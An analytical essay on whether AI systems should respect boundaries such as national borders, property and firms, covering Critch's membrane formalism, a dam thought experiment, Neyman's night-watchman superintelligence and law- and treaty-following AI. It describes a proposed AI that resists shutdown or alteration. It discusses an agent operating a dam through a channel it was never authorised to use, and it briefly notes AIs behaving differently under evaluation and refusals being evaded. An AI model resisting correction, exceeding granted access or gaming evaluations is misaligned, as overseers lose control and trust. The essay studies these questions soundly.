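# Should AI respect national borders, property and firms as boundaries?

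## What it means to treat a state, a property or a firm as a boundary

In AI safety research, a boundary is the layer that separates a system from its surroundings and through which influence passes in and out. A cell's membrane is the standard example, and many writers use "membrane" instead of "boundary". Several researchers have proposed that a powerful AI should respect boundaries, meaning roughly that it should not act on what lies inside one without permission from somebody entitled to give it. This requires much less than a complete theory of human values, since an AI could respect a person's skin without first working out what that person wants from life.

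The idea is easiest to accept for skin, but its proponents also apply it to national borders, fenced land, and organizations such as companies. If they are right, one short principle could cover how an AI treats a bacterium, a homeowner and a government.

Much of this goes back to the essays of one AI researcher, Andrew Critch. His *Acausal normalcy* (2023) defines boundaries as "the approximate causal separation of regions", where the regions may lie in physical space or in an abstract one such as cyberspace. Causal separation means that events on one side affect the other side only through the layer between them. The separation is approximate because every real layer leaks, as when skin lets in some viruses or a fence fails to stop smoke. Critch gives six examples of boundaries: a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a local computer network,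 the lasting separation of two social groups, and a national border, which divides a state from its neighbours or from international waters. He later applies the idea to firms, suggesting that one company should not have free access to another's bank accounts.

Critch also warns that a boundary is more than "an arbitrary constraint or social norm", as quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), a survey of the early writing on the subject. This fits the start of his list better than the end. A cell membrane would still separate inside from outside if everybody forgot about it, but a border across open grassland would not. The yard fence is a mixed case, because the fence stops dogs but the property line, which may be a metre away, does not.

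Other proponents have been more cautious about including nations and institutions. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024) is an exchange with David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad and who at the time had about £50 million of British government money for his programme. In it, he agrees, "to first order", that the boundaries he has in mind are those around humans, to some degree those around plants and animals, and maybe those of nations and institutions. His uncertainty about nations matters a good deal for an AI that has to decide whether to cross a national border.

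### Influence in, influence out

The mathematics starts from the Markov blanket, a concept from statistics. Suppose a clerk works in a sealed room with one slot for incoming letters and another for outgoing ones, and the clerk and the street outside affect each other only through these slots. Somebody who had read every letter would learn nothing more about the clerk by watching the street. The letters are a Markov blanket around the clerk, which is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once an observer knows those variables, the two sides carry no further information about each other.

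The neuroscientist Karl Friston, in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), divides a Markov blanket into sensory states, through which the outside influences the inside, and active states, through which the inside influences the outside. Critch makes nearly the same division in his formal definition of a boundary, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. The passive part of a boundary consists of the features that the surroundings mostly control, and the active part consists of those that the inside, which he calls the viscera, mostly controls. On this scheme, a country's immigration desks would belong mainly to the passive part and its diplomats to the active part. For a firm, incoming orders might be passive and outgoing payments active.

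Critch then turns "approximate" into a quantity. Write E for the environment, P for the passive part, A for the active part and V for the viscera, and let t count moments in time. Influence that gets in without passing through the passive part is infiltration:

$$\text{Infiltration} = \operatorname{Agg}_t \; I\big(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1};\; E_t \,\mid\, V_t, A_t, P_t\big)$$

The term I is conditional mutual information. It measures how much the environment's state helps an observer predict the system's next state if the observer already knows the system's present state, including its boundary. Agg combines the values of I from different moments, for instance by averaging them or taking the largest. If the result is zero, nothing reaches the inside except through the proper channel. Exfiltration measures, in the same way, the influence that leaks out past the active part of the boundary. If both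 measures are zero, the boundary is perfect.

Critch's formal definition also requires the boundary and the viscera to make decisions together that keep the whole arrangement going. A state plausibly does this through its ministries and army, and a firm through its managers. A field makes no decisions and does nothing to remain a field, so on this definition the line around it has to belong to the boundary of something else, such as the farmer or the company that farms it. The looser definition, causal separation of regions, avoids this problem, but it also includes things that nobody thinks an AI should respect, such as a vacuum flask.

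Some dispute whether Markov blankets can pick out real agents. In *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, Abram Demski passed on an objection from Sam Eisenstat. In a model of the world whose variables describe small regions of space and time, a blanket is a fixed set of those variables, which the modeller must choose before knowing how events turn out. If an animal jumps left or right depending on what it sees, any fixed set will either miss part of the animal or include empty air. A modeller could instead give the animal its own variable, but only after locating the animal by some other means, so the blanket would not have helped to find it.

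The reply was that the variables need not be tied to fixed locations. For example, "the temperature of the skin" is a valid variable wherever the skin is. Demski accepted that the objection relied on an unnecessary assumption, but he thought the fix might lose the causal structure that gives "in" and "out" their meaning.

The puzzle is minor for a state with fixed territory but serious for a firm, because a firm is in no particular place. Its money sits in several banks, its staff work from home, and its contracts are promises. A blanket around it would need variables like "the balance of the company's accounts", and somebody would already have to know which accounts those are, which in practice the law determines. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues similarly that a blanket can describe how an organism's inner and outer variables relate, but cannot explain why the inner ones belong to a single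 living thing. It suggests that the explanation is organizational closure, the way an organism produces and maintains the causes that keep it running.

The formalism can therefore be used to state what a border or a firm's edge would have to be like to count as a boundary, and to measure leaks once somebody has drawn the line. It is less useful for finding the line. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility that social groups have blankets of their own, nested above those of their members, but offers this as a way of conceptualizing them. Critch's essay likewise defines infiltration but doesn't work it out for any actual country.

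### The surgeon

An AI that could locate every boundary perfectly would still need a way to decide how to treat them. Dalrymple gives the example of a patient who consents to surgery to remove a cancerous tumour. An AI that treated the skin as a boundary that must never be cut would stop the operation, and the patient would die of the cancer.

A crossing is any act that affects what lies inside a boundary, and it is a violation only if nobody entitled to permit it has done so. A surgeon's incision and a mugger's stab both cross the boundary of a body, but the incision is not a violation because the patient agreed to it. Critch similarly describes respecting a boundary as approaching it in ways that depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side. His example is a pair of paramecia, single-celled organisms that open their membranes to each other to exchange DNA. Each cell's own decision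 process leads it to open, so the exchange crosses two boundaries and violates neither.

Dalrymple uses "boundary protocols" to mean the procedures by which parties open their boundaries to each other. He regards them as the better and more ambitious version of the idea, but says he does not see how to work out the mathematics for them.

Consent is simpler in the surgeon's case than for states and firms, because the person who owns the body can give it. Someone has to consent on a company's behalf, and it is not obvious whether the night engineer can or whether it takes a director. Even the surgeon's case gets harder when the patient is unconscious. Doctors in many countries may then operate in an emergency, on the assumption that the patient would agree, but it is much less clear what a country would agree to.

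### What the legal lines keep out

Four legal terms describe the lines in question, and they keep out different things.

Sovereignty is a state's claim to supreme authority within its territory and to independence from other states. The first half of this definition matches the core meaning in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Sovereignty*. For the second half, international lawyers still cite *Island of Palmas* (1928), an arbitration between the United States and the Netherlands over a small island. The arbitrator, Max Huber, described independence as the right to carry out a state's functions in a part of the globe "to the exclusion of any other State". Sovereignty therefore keeps out government by other states, including their police, tax collectors and troops, but it does not by itself keep out foreign visitors or river water.

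Jurisdiction is legal authority to make rules, judge cases or enforce decisions, and these three powers can belong to different states. A country may forbid its citizens to pay bribes abroad and try them for it at home, but may still have no right to send officers abroad to arrest them. A state's border therefore keeps out other states' officers but does little to keep out their laws, so two countries' laws can apply to the same act.

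Property is a right over a thing, and it holds against people in general. The owner may use the thing, can usually sell it, and may exclude anyone who has neither the owner's permission nor a legal right to enter. Property does not keep out the state, which taxes land, inspects dams and can take either under certain conditions.

A legal person is an entity, such as a company, that can own things, owe money and go to court in its own name. Its boundary encloses its assets and debts. This boundary stops a shareholder's personal creditors from taking the company's money and, as a rule, stops the company's creditors from taking the shareholder's house. Critch's example of the two companies' bank accounts depends on legal personhood, since without it there would be no fact about which account belonged to which company.

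A membrane physically stops molecules, whereas the boundary of a state, a property or a firm stops people who know about it, largely because officials will act if somebody ignores it. A reader who responded to Dalrymple's exchange concluded that boundaries could express property rights or a town's sovereignty, but that culture, local law and custom determine where they run, so they vary widely from place to place. The reader saw this as partly an advantage, since developers could then build an AI to match whatever boundaries the law already protects.

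### The dam

An invented case involves all three boundaries at once. An AI agent runs a city's flood defences. A private company owns a dam upstream, across an international border, in a valley claimed by two states, neither of them the city's own. After days of rain the dam is about to fail, and if it does, the flood will kill people in the city. Opening the gates now would relieve the pressure and save them, but it would send water down a relief channel onto farmland that a collapse would spare. The company gave the city a data link for reading the water level, and the link also happens to accept commands to the gates. The agent has tried to contact the company and both governments, but nobody with authority over the dam answers. May the agent operate the company's dam?

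To do so, the agent would have to use a computer network for a purpose its owner never approved, operate someone else's machinery, and flood farmers' land. Because a city is a public body, the agent's command might also count as one state performing a government function on another's territory, which *Island of Palmas* reserves to the sovereign. Judged by causal separation, however, the valley and the city look more like one region than two, because the border does not slow the river.

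On Dalrymple's account, failing to help someone does not breach their boundary. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* treats the defence of a nation's borders much as it treats a bacterium's membrane, and a reader commented on the post with several hard cases, asking which of them pierce a membrane. Dalrymple replied that walling a person inside their house with concrete probably would, but destroying all their food without touching them almost surely would not. Withholding a cure from a dying person definitely would not, he wrote, because failing to help is not an impact in the relevant sense. By that reasoning, an agent that leaves the gates shut violates nobody's boundary, even though people in the city drown. Dalrymple thinks boundary rules are not enough alone and need a handful of positive goals beside them, such as clean water and food. But a positive goal of saving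 lives would give the agent a reason to open the gates, and the boundary rules would not settle whether that goal or the boundary should give way.

Views differ on a few questions, all of which the dam raises. One is which boundaries count. The skin of the people downstream surely does, but the company's ownership may count only because of what it does for human beings, and a border that two governments dispute may count for nothing until they settle it. Critch thinks boundaries also matter in bargaining because they determine what each side can fall back on, which would be a reason to take even political boundaries seriously.

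The city's agent also needs someone's permission. The candidates include the company's directors, either government, and the farmers whose fields will flood. It might instead be able to rely on presumed consent, as the surgeon does with the unconscious patient.

These boundaries may also conflict. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes that an agent facing hard limits from several parties may do only what all of them permit. This rule is clear and cautious, but it might leave the agent at the dam with no permitted act if one government required it to open the gates in an emergency and the other forbade any foreigner to touch them. For conflicts between mere preferences, the paper calls for an explicit and accountable rule. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which of the parties' demands are hard limits.

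Finally, boundaries change. Cells divide and merge without anyone's approval. Land is sold, companies merge or go bankrupt, and borders have moved by treaty and by conquest. If one of the two states had seized the valley by force a year ago, would the agent have to ask that state's permission or the other's?

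## The view that one boundary principle holds from cells to nations

Critch thinks a few principles for dealing with anything that has an inside should work at every size. In a passage that *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* reproduces, he writes that these principles are not unique to humans and are simple enough to carry over between species and between "scales of organization". His best argument for extending them to states comes from bargaining theory.

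### The protected fallback

Suppose a gas field lies under the border between two states. Together they could get 100 out of it. If they fail to agree, each can drill on its own side and get 30. Game theorists call these fallbacks the disagreement point, and Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, points out how much the outcome depends on it. When the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, many arrangements can be stable, so game theory alone does not predict which one they will reach. Bargaining theory narrows the choice to one, but its usual solutions take the disagreement point as given.

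The best known is John Nash's. It gives the first state the share x that makes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks as large as possible. If the fallbacks are $d_1$ and $d_2$, and each side values every unit equally, then

$$x = \frac{100 + d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

With fallbacks of 30 each, the states settle at 50 and 50.

Now suppose the first state could seize a strip of its neighbour's land if the talks broke down. Drilling from the strip would raise its own fallback to 40 and cut the neighbour's to 10. The formula now gives the first state 65 and the neighbour 35, even if the first state never takes the strip, as long as the neighbour believes that it would.

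Only the difference between the fallbacks enters the formula, so a state gains by damaging its neighbour's fallback even if it gets nothing for itself. If it could burn the neighbour's wells while lowering its own fallback by 10, the fallbacks would be 20 and 10, and it would settle for 55. Both sides then have a reason to arm. The first would pay up to 15 for the power to seize the strip and the second up to 15 to prevent it, and this spending would produce no gas.

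Nash wrote in 1953 that what people do during a negotiation can change what they get if it fails. Critch proposes giving each party a safe position to return to if it walks away. A family that turns down an offer for its house can go on living there as before, because other people mostly leave it alone. A border is supposed to give a state the same protection when it refuses a deal.

Critch labels this part of his essay as research ideas, and its argument has a gap, because any boundary that holds would satisfy it. If the first state took the strip last year and everyone agreed to respect borders from today, the fallbacks would stay at 40 and 10, and the neighbour would get 35 in every later negotiation of this kind.

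The political scientists Rider and Owsiak (2021), in *A Theory of Border Settlement*, similarly treat the making of real borders as bargaining, with poor information and commitment problems as the usual obstacles. A commitment problem arises when one side cannot make a promise believable, which they trace to the value of the territory. In the gas case, the first state could ask for the strip in a treaty and promise never to exploit its stronger position, but the neighbour would have little reason to believe it.

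A party can also reveal its fallback without meaning to. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* retells an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A seller hopes to get 500 to 800 dollars for a used computer, and the buyer is willing to pay 400 to 600. They might settle at 550, but a buyer who notices that the seller is pleased with that price will push for less. An AI that could predict a government's decisions well enough might shift a settlement in the same way without touching the government's territory.

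### Who would guard it

A family's fallback depends partly on the police, but no police force stands above states. Some proponents would have many parties guard boundaries by keeping each other in check. In Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a book chapter, Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson describe civilization as already a kind of superintelligence. It combines the knowledge of people and institutions that have different goals, without requiring them to agree on what is good. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson would admit AIs to this arrangement by consent, on the same terms as humans. They prefer this to building one all-powerful AI with the right values, partly because philosophers have never settled which values those are. In their view, nobody needs to worry about an AI that wants more resources if it can get them only through voluntary exchange.

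They argue that AIs might keep trading with humans even after surpassing them at everything, because both sides can gain when each specializes in what it does comparatively well. But this is a gain over what each side would have without trade, so it depends on that fallback being safe. A party strong enough to take the other's land doesn't need to trade for its crops. The three accept something close to this when they warn that the mutual expectation of voluntary dealing can collapse if one entity grows so large that the rest of the world is not much bigger.

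They also see a danger on the way there. A state that expects a rival's AI to soon take over the world has a reason to attack first, even if no AI could do that.

Duettmann (2023), in *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches*, takes two rules for boundaries from computer security. The first is to seal off each component, as some programming systems do, so that other components can only send it requests, which it handles by its own logic. The second, the principle of least authority, gives whoever carries out a request only the rights that the request needs, as when a customer gives a courier a parcel but not the house key. Duettmann finds units of this kind nested at every level, from organelles and cells up to organizations. She expects the parties to keep renegotiating their boundaries, so designers can do little more than set the starting conditions.

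Eric Neyman (2025), in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, proposes a single artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human, as a guard between countries. It takes its name and role from the night-watchman state, an idea that the philosopher Robert Nozick made popular, which does nothing except protect people from violence and theft and keep its monopoly on force. Neyman has in mind a world where the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, war is possible, and researchers have more or less learned to make AIs that they can trust. The watchman might then be the centrepiece of a treaty that ends the race.

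Its main duty would be to stop countries from invading each other. If it saw Russia preparing to attack Poland, it would tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead anyway, it would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would also prevent genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, using as little surveillance as possible, but would leave individual murders to national police.

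The watchman would block the training of rival superintelligences or audit them closely, because another superintelligence would be the greatest threat to its work. Neyman intends the limit on other AIs to rise as the watchman improves itself and more capable AIs become safe. The watchman might earn the resources for this by taking part in the world economy. It would resist being shut down or altered except through procedures fixed in advance. Neyman also gives it duties to stop early claims to outer space and to prevent bad arrangements from becoming permanent.

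The major powers would first negotiate a document setting out these duties, much like a model specification, which is a developer's statement of how its AI model should behave. They would then inspect the training closely enough to confirm that nobody had tampered with it. Neyman expects hard bargaining and thinks China may not agree without an explicit exception for Taiwan, which he would find sad but perhaps necessary. His precedent is the American Constitution, whose framers compromised over the slave trade because they all wanted a union. That precedent is less reassuring than he suggests, because the people the compromise harmed most had no part in it.

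Changing the watchman's duties, or retiring it, would take a consensus of the world's major powers. The rules would not name the United States or China, in case neither is a major power in a hundred years. Poland would be protected but would have no vote on the terms unless it came to count as a major power.

One reader of the proposal wrote that war is the last resort in today's politics, so if the watchman bans it, a great deal depends on what replaces it. This reader thought that present property rights without war might work on Earth, but not for resources that nobody has claimed. Another reader doubted that any major nation would give up invasion as a last resort.

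Where the watchman's rules are unclear, one option Neyman mentions is to do whatever would be a fair bargain among the powers in proportion to their power. This would leave some of the old leverage in place, and in the gas case it could bring back the 65 and 35 that the ban on force was meant to prevent. He also wants the watchman to forbid extortion, such as the United States threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. Drawing a picture at home crosses nobody's border, so to forbid this the watchman would need a theory of unfair pressure as well as knowledge of where the borders are.

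After writing his post, Neyman learned that Dalrymple and the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler had considered much the same idea in 2022 under nearly the same name. Dalrymple's version scores an outcome by the boundary violations the worst-off citizen suffers, so a government cannot make up for killing one person by treating everybody else well. If one state annexed another's province and nobody resisted or got hurt, Neyman's watchman would have failed at its main task, but Dalrymple's score might hardly change. Dalrymple's later plan also confines the powerful AI and lets people take from it only plans for bounded tasks that verifiably respect the boundaries of humans, while Neyman's watchman acts in the world by itself.

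The objection to any such watchman is that it would hold more power than any government ever has. One reader called a global monopoly on violence alarmingly close to global authoritarianism, and suggested several watchmen with separate territories, so that people could move to the one that suited them. Neyman considers having an American and a Chinese watchman, each overseeing the other's side. He acknowledges that this doesn't settle what happens if one wants to defend Taiwan and the other wants to prevent that.

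### Measuring a border's leaks

An AI that guards boundaries needs to know where they are. Critch's language often suggests that boundaries exist in nature. If they do, his measure of infiltration, meaning influence that gets in without going through the proper channel, should help find them. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* contains no worked example for a state, but simple ones are easy to construct.

A foreign radio station sends one of two equally likely messages each evening, and listeners across the border act on what they hear. If the boundary consists of the border posts, an observer who watches them learns nothing about the message, and infiltration is one bit an evening. If the boundary includes every radio set in the country, the observer already knows the message and infiltration is zero, but the boundary then runs through every home with a radio.

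Trade gives a low figure for a different reason. Goods that clear customs enter by the proper channel, so only smuggling adds to infiltration. A country could buy all its gas through one pipeline from a hostile neighbour and still score zero, although the neighbour could ruin it by cutting off the supply. *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* defines autonomy, for nations as well as individuals, roughly as the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others behave adversarially, and argues that interventions in favour of economic efficiency often undermine it. A border can therefore have almost no infiltration on Critch's measure and still do little to protect the fallback that his bargaining argument requires.

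Migrants are harder to fit into this view. Someone who goes through passport control uses the proper channel and someone who wades across a river at night does not, but both become part of the inside if the state is a territory. If the state is its citizens, emigrants remain part of the inside while living abroad, and the line on the map is no longer the boundary.

The formula requires choosing the length of a time step. Critch doubts that this choice is crucial, but it can change the result for a state that shares a river. Suppose water takes six hours to travel from a dam to a city and crosses the border halfway. With one-hour steps, a flood shows up in the river at the border well before it reaches the city, so the infiltration is zero. With one-day steps, the condition of the dam this morning helps to predict a flood in the city tomorrow morning, even though the river at the border still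 looks normal. The infiltration is then above zero.

Physical influence takes time to travel, so if the time steps are short enough, nothing can get past a thick ring of land and air without first showing up in the ring. This is as true of an arbitrary circle on a map as of a ring that follows Belgium's border. A reader of the *«Boundaries/Membranes»* survey cited a result by Dalton Sakthivadivel that boundaries, in the sense of sparse connections between parts, are ubiquitous in complex systems. An AI that found boundaries everywhere would still have to choose which ones to respect.

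Critch's requirement that a system act to keep itself going rules out the compass circle because nobody maintains it, whereas Belgium employs people to maintain its border. This seems right, and it is the best reason to think a state resembles an organism more than a field does. Still, Belgium's officials learn where the border runs from treaties and maps.

### Found or agreed

Critch says that a boundary is more than a social norm. He treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences and thinks they describe the real divisions of the world better. But Belgium's case suggests that a border is hard to tell apart from the norm that people should respect it. Dalrymple is less sure about nations. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he gives his ultimate goal as formal rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy or shutting them out of cooperation. A border would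 matter to such rules mainly through what happens to the people behind it.

The reader who told Critch that property and local sovereignty depend on culture, law and custom was making a distinction that Critch's list of examples blurs. A human body usually has one obvious boundary, but a plot of land or a municipality has several possible ones, and people have to choose among them. The reader guessed that obvious boundaries might be enough for preserving life, but even there had doubts about when a fetus gets its own boundary and how much alcohol one person may serve another.

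Lawyers have argued more strongly that borders are conventions. *International Borders Yours Mine and Ours* describes them as cooperative institutions that states consented to in order to avoid conflict, and rejects the idea that a border is one state's assertion of its sovereignty. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, made a formally similar point in response to Critch. He would count a boundary as part of both the organism and its environment. This sounds odd for skin but natural for a border, since France's border with Spain is also Spain's border with France.

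Critch replies that conventions about boundaries are not arbitrary. He suspects that respect for boundaries is a Schelling concept, meaning one that parties converge on without discussing it, because each expects the others to. Terms such as causation and mutual information mean the same to very different minds, so rules that use them should be easier to agree on than one species' particular tastes. Critch calls this speculation, though he thinks it could be turned into a theorem. The argument seems more persuasive for skin than for a straight border across a desert, which no study of information flow would reveal. But an outsider can check where a published treaty border lies about as easily as where a membrane does.

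Another reply is based on repeated play. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* uses the example of poker players who deceive others about their bets. If a table tolerates this, honest players leave for a better one, so tables that enforce honesty win out. The argument is weaker for states. Poland, for example, can choose its allies and trading partners, but it cannot move away from a predatory neighbour.

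I think the view is easiest to defend if its proponents give up the claim that national borders are natural. They can still say that one rule, no crossing without consent, applies at every scale, and that the location of national borders is a matter of agreement. This is enough for the bargaining argument, which works for any line that both sides expect to be respected.

The drawback is that the rule gives no answer where there is no agreement. Even "settled" is ambiguous. Rider and Owsiak (2021), in *Conceptual Foundations*, note that scholars use it both for a border that both sides have agreed on and for one that both are satisfied with. A reader asked Neyman what his watchman would do if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. That is a violation if Taiwan is a separate state and ordinary policing if it is a province. The watchman cannot determine which it is from the leakage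 measure or the protected fallback.

### The dam

The city's agent faces less of this difficulty than one might expect. Two states claim the valley, but whichever is right, the company's network and the farmers' fields lie inside somebody's boundary. Duettmann describes Critch's idea of respect as using only the channels that the other side has opened from within. The company opened a channel for reading the water level but never decided to open the one that moves the gates, so by this standard the agent may not move them, even if it finds a way to.

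On this plain reading, the agent leaves the gates shut, even if people drown because there isn't time to get everybody out. It may do anything on the city's side, such as warning people, moving them to higher ground and opening the city's sluices, and it should keep calling the company and both governments.

Protecting the fallback is a reason to accept even that. If agents took over upstream dams whenever their own estimates favoured it, every upstream state would have a weaker fallback in later talks about the river, and dam owners might stop sharing their water readings, which would make later floods more dangerous. But these are guesses about future behaviour, and they have to be weighed against the lives of people who are about to die.

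Dalrymple's scoring instead favors opening the gates, provided that it counts harm from any source and the agent can make sure that nobody is in the fields. A flood would plausibly count, since his boundary approach aims to prevent deaths from pandemics as well as violence. The worst-off citizen is then somebody who drowns if the gates stay shut, but a farmer with a ruined crop if they open.

So the answer depends on whether an AI should refrain from violating boundaries itself or should keep violations low overall, whoever or whatever causes them. The compiler of the *«Boundaries/Membranes»* survey faced the same choice when a reader raised hard cases. He said he wasn't sure whether the theory needed a rule to minimize net violations, and he disliked how close that came to utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if it produces the best total result.

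## The view that AI should respect the boundaries existing law draws

People have already settled the boundaries of most plots of land, companies and countries, and recorded them in land registers, company registers and treaties. An AI could use those boundaries and follow any changes that a court or legislature makes to them.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case for designing AI systems to comply with the law. Its main argument is about who decides how AI should behave. Employees of AI companies write most of the principles that shape today's systems, and outsiders can see or influence little of this. In a democracy under the rule of law, legislators make rules in public, citizens can comment on draft regulations and serve on juries, and officials often have to give reasons for what they do. People can also amend or repeal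 a law they come to regret, so existing institutions would keep the rules that AI systems follow up to date.

Law also has practical advantages over moral principles. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, point out that law comes from a small set of recognized sources, such as constitutions, statutes and court decisions, whereas no written list of moral principles has comparable standing. Law also has procedures for settling disputes, so a court can decide who owns a strip of garden even if the neighbours never agree on who deserves it.

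Existing law has its strongest claim to legitimacy inside a single democracy. A country's voters have some say over its immigration rules, but the foreigners those rules keep out have none, and many governments that register land and guard borders never won a free election. Kolt and colleagues base their claim on democracies, and they treat obeying the law as a minimum requirement for an AI. They think an AI should clearly refuse to carry out laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about ordinary unjust laws, such as a tax that mostly harms a minority too weak to change it. Obeying every such law could magnify the injustice, but an AI that chose which laws to obey could erode the rule of law. They mention international human rights law as one check.

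An AI might also obey the law too strictly. Legislators write many rules expecting that people will sometimes break them and that the police will sometimes not enforce them. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never exceeds the speed limit, even in a medical emergency.

### An agent that refuses illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) turn this into a proposal for AI agents. A law-following AI is loyal to its user or owner but refuses to break the law for them. O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent that is loyal but not law-following an "AI henchman". They would require agents to be law-following in high-stakes settings, above all in government, and the requirement would cover a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law.

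They focus on government because immunity rules often protect officials and the state from having to pay damages, so lawsuits after the fact do little to restrain it. Human officials have other reasons to refuse an illegal order, such as conscience and the fear of prison. An agent trained only to do what its principal wants may have none of these, so the restraint has to be part of its design.

Earlier legal scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few rules into code. AI systems can now read statutes and judgments with some reliability. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want agents that find the relevant law, keep track of changes and consult lawyers in hard cases. They would also place legal duties on the agents themselves. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies this as their central innovation, because the agents would have duties without the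 full rights of legal persons.

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, asks whether relying on existing law would still work for AIs that outperform humans. Legislators wrote existing law for people, and many offences depend on what the offender intended or on what a reasonable person would have done. Billions of agents could each make small decisions that are lawful and harmless by themselves but destructive in total. Kolt also discusses a scenario in which the security researcher Bruce Schneier imagined giving an AI all the world's laws and financial data and telling it to make as much money as it legally can. It would probably find loopholes that humans never notice. Testing might not reveal the problem, since AI systems often recognize evaluations and behave differently during them.

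Kolt considers a remedy drawn from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished people who obey a rule to avoid punishment from people who accept it as a standard for their own conduct. The difference would matter for boundaries because an agent that followed only the wording of property law could buy every field around a village and close all the paths that no law keeps open. Kolt thinks it is an open question whether anybody can build an agent that accepts rules in Hart's sense.

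Domestic law protects foreign territory poorly. Many states authorize their intelligence services to break into computers abroad in ways that they forbid at home. An AI agent that followed only its own country's statutes could obey an order to break into a foreign government's network without violating any of them. To respect borders, it would also have to follow international law.

### Treaties as the text to follow

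In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) extend the idea of law-following AI to treaties. A treaty-following agent carries out its government's instructions except where doing so would breach a treaty the government has designated in advance. For now, they limit the proposal to agents deployed by states and to new treaties about AI. They leave older obligations for later work, reasoning that if the proposal fails in this narrow case, it will probably fail in the wider one.

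Proponents of this view base the legitimacy of treaties on state consent, because no world legislature exists. Other things being equal, a treaty that governments negotiated and signed is a more legitimate guide for an AI than a code that one company or one state wrote alone. This argument is weaker when the treaty affects states that did not sign it. Two powers might agree on how their agents may treat a third country's harbours. The treaty could not bind the third country, but an agent that followed it would still treat the harbours as the two powers had agreed.

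Maas and Olasunkanmi also explain why a government might want its own AI agents to refuse orders to break a treaty. A diplomat or soldier who receives such an order may object on moral grounds, leak it, or worry about foreign sanctions and later prosecution. A lawless AI agent would have much less reason to hesitate, and Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines went along with requests to cheat far more often than people did. Such an agent might also break the treaty without any order because doing so seemed to help its government. Other states could not tell whether the government had ordered the breach and might assume it had, so even a government that meant to keep its word would have trouble convincing them.

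Treaty partners might need fewer inspections of each other's secrets if their agents refused by design. Each would still have to find out whether the other had built its agents that way.

### Sovereignty in the model specification

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a high-stakes version of this problem. The United States gets powerful AI well before anybody else, and its rivals fear that it could use the AI to end their existence as independent states, which the paper calls trampling. Patell and Guest are not certain that such an advantage is possible, but even so, a rival might start a war to prevent it. One way for the United States to reassure its rivals would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of American AI models. It has already pledged such respect in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint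 statement with China. These AIs would only be less willing to help their own country invade its neighbours, whereas Neyman's night-watchman would stop every country from doing so.

The clause would give rivals some evidence that Americans still valued sovereignty, even if people in the United States could easily get around the clause. The evidence would be stronger if procedures made the clause hard to delete. Rivals might also treat a company's clause as a statement about the government, since Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo as an extension of American state power.

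The evidence would be limited, however. A government that planned to dominate its rivals would have good reason to publish the same clause, since doing so is easy and might keep rivals from attacking before it was ready. Breaking the promise later would damage its reputation, but a country that could dominate all others might not care. Leaders also change, and the same leaders may want more once they can take it. But rivals may not need much reassurance. They may doubt that such dominance is possible, or that the United States will achieve it or use it, and they may expect to catch up within a few years. In that case, a modest signal might be enough to prevent a war.

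A guarantee that every American AI would refuse to help trample another country, whoever gave the order, would be far stronger than a signal. Nobody knows how to build this, because users can still get AI systems to do things that developers have trained them to refuse. Checking it would be harder still. A rival would have to confirm that the American AIs it knows about refuse, while American developers try to keep their methods secret, and rule out an undisclosed AI in a data centre it has never heard of. Even a successful inspection might not stay valid for long, because anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply remove trained refusals. An AI could also contribute to an attack indirectly, by helping with ordinary research that people later turn into a weapon.

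Another problem is that AI systems already help to develop their successors, so an AI that respected sovereignty might help to build one that did not. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to work on any successor that lacked the same guarantee. If each system had a 95 percent chance of passing the guarantee on, independently of the rest, it would have only about a 36 percent chance of lasting through twenty successors. Even if the scheme worked, it would deliberately reduce developers' ability to correct an AI whose goals turned out to be wrong. The same technique could also make a malicious principle permanent.

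Even if a clause telling an AI to respect boundaries worked perfectly, it would need to specify what counts as a violation. An AI cannot respect sovereignty without knowing whether a trade embargo, a smuggled rifle or smoke drifting across a border violates it.

### What states owe each other

The UN Charter of 1945 contains the basic rules. Article 2(1) bases the organization on the sovereign equality of its members, so Tuvalu's border has the same legal standing as China's. Article 2(4) prohibits members from threatening or using force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except when the Security Council takes enforcement measures.

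Article 2(7) binds the UN, so the matching duty between states has to come from another source. The Friendly Relations Declaration, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in 1970, rules out intervention in another state's internal or external affairs for any reason. It also forbids states to use force to settle border disputes or to recognize land taken by force as lawfully acquired. General Assembly declarations are not binding in themselves, but the International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, has treated governments' support for this one as evidence of customary law, which is formed by what states do and accept as binding.

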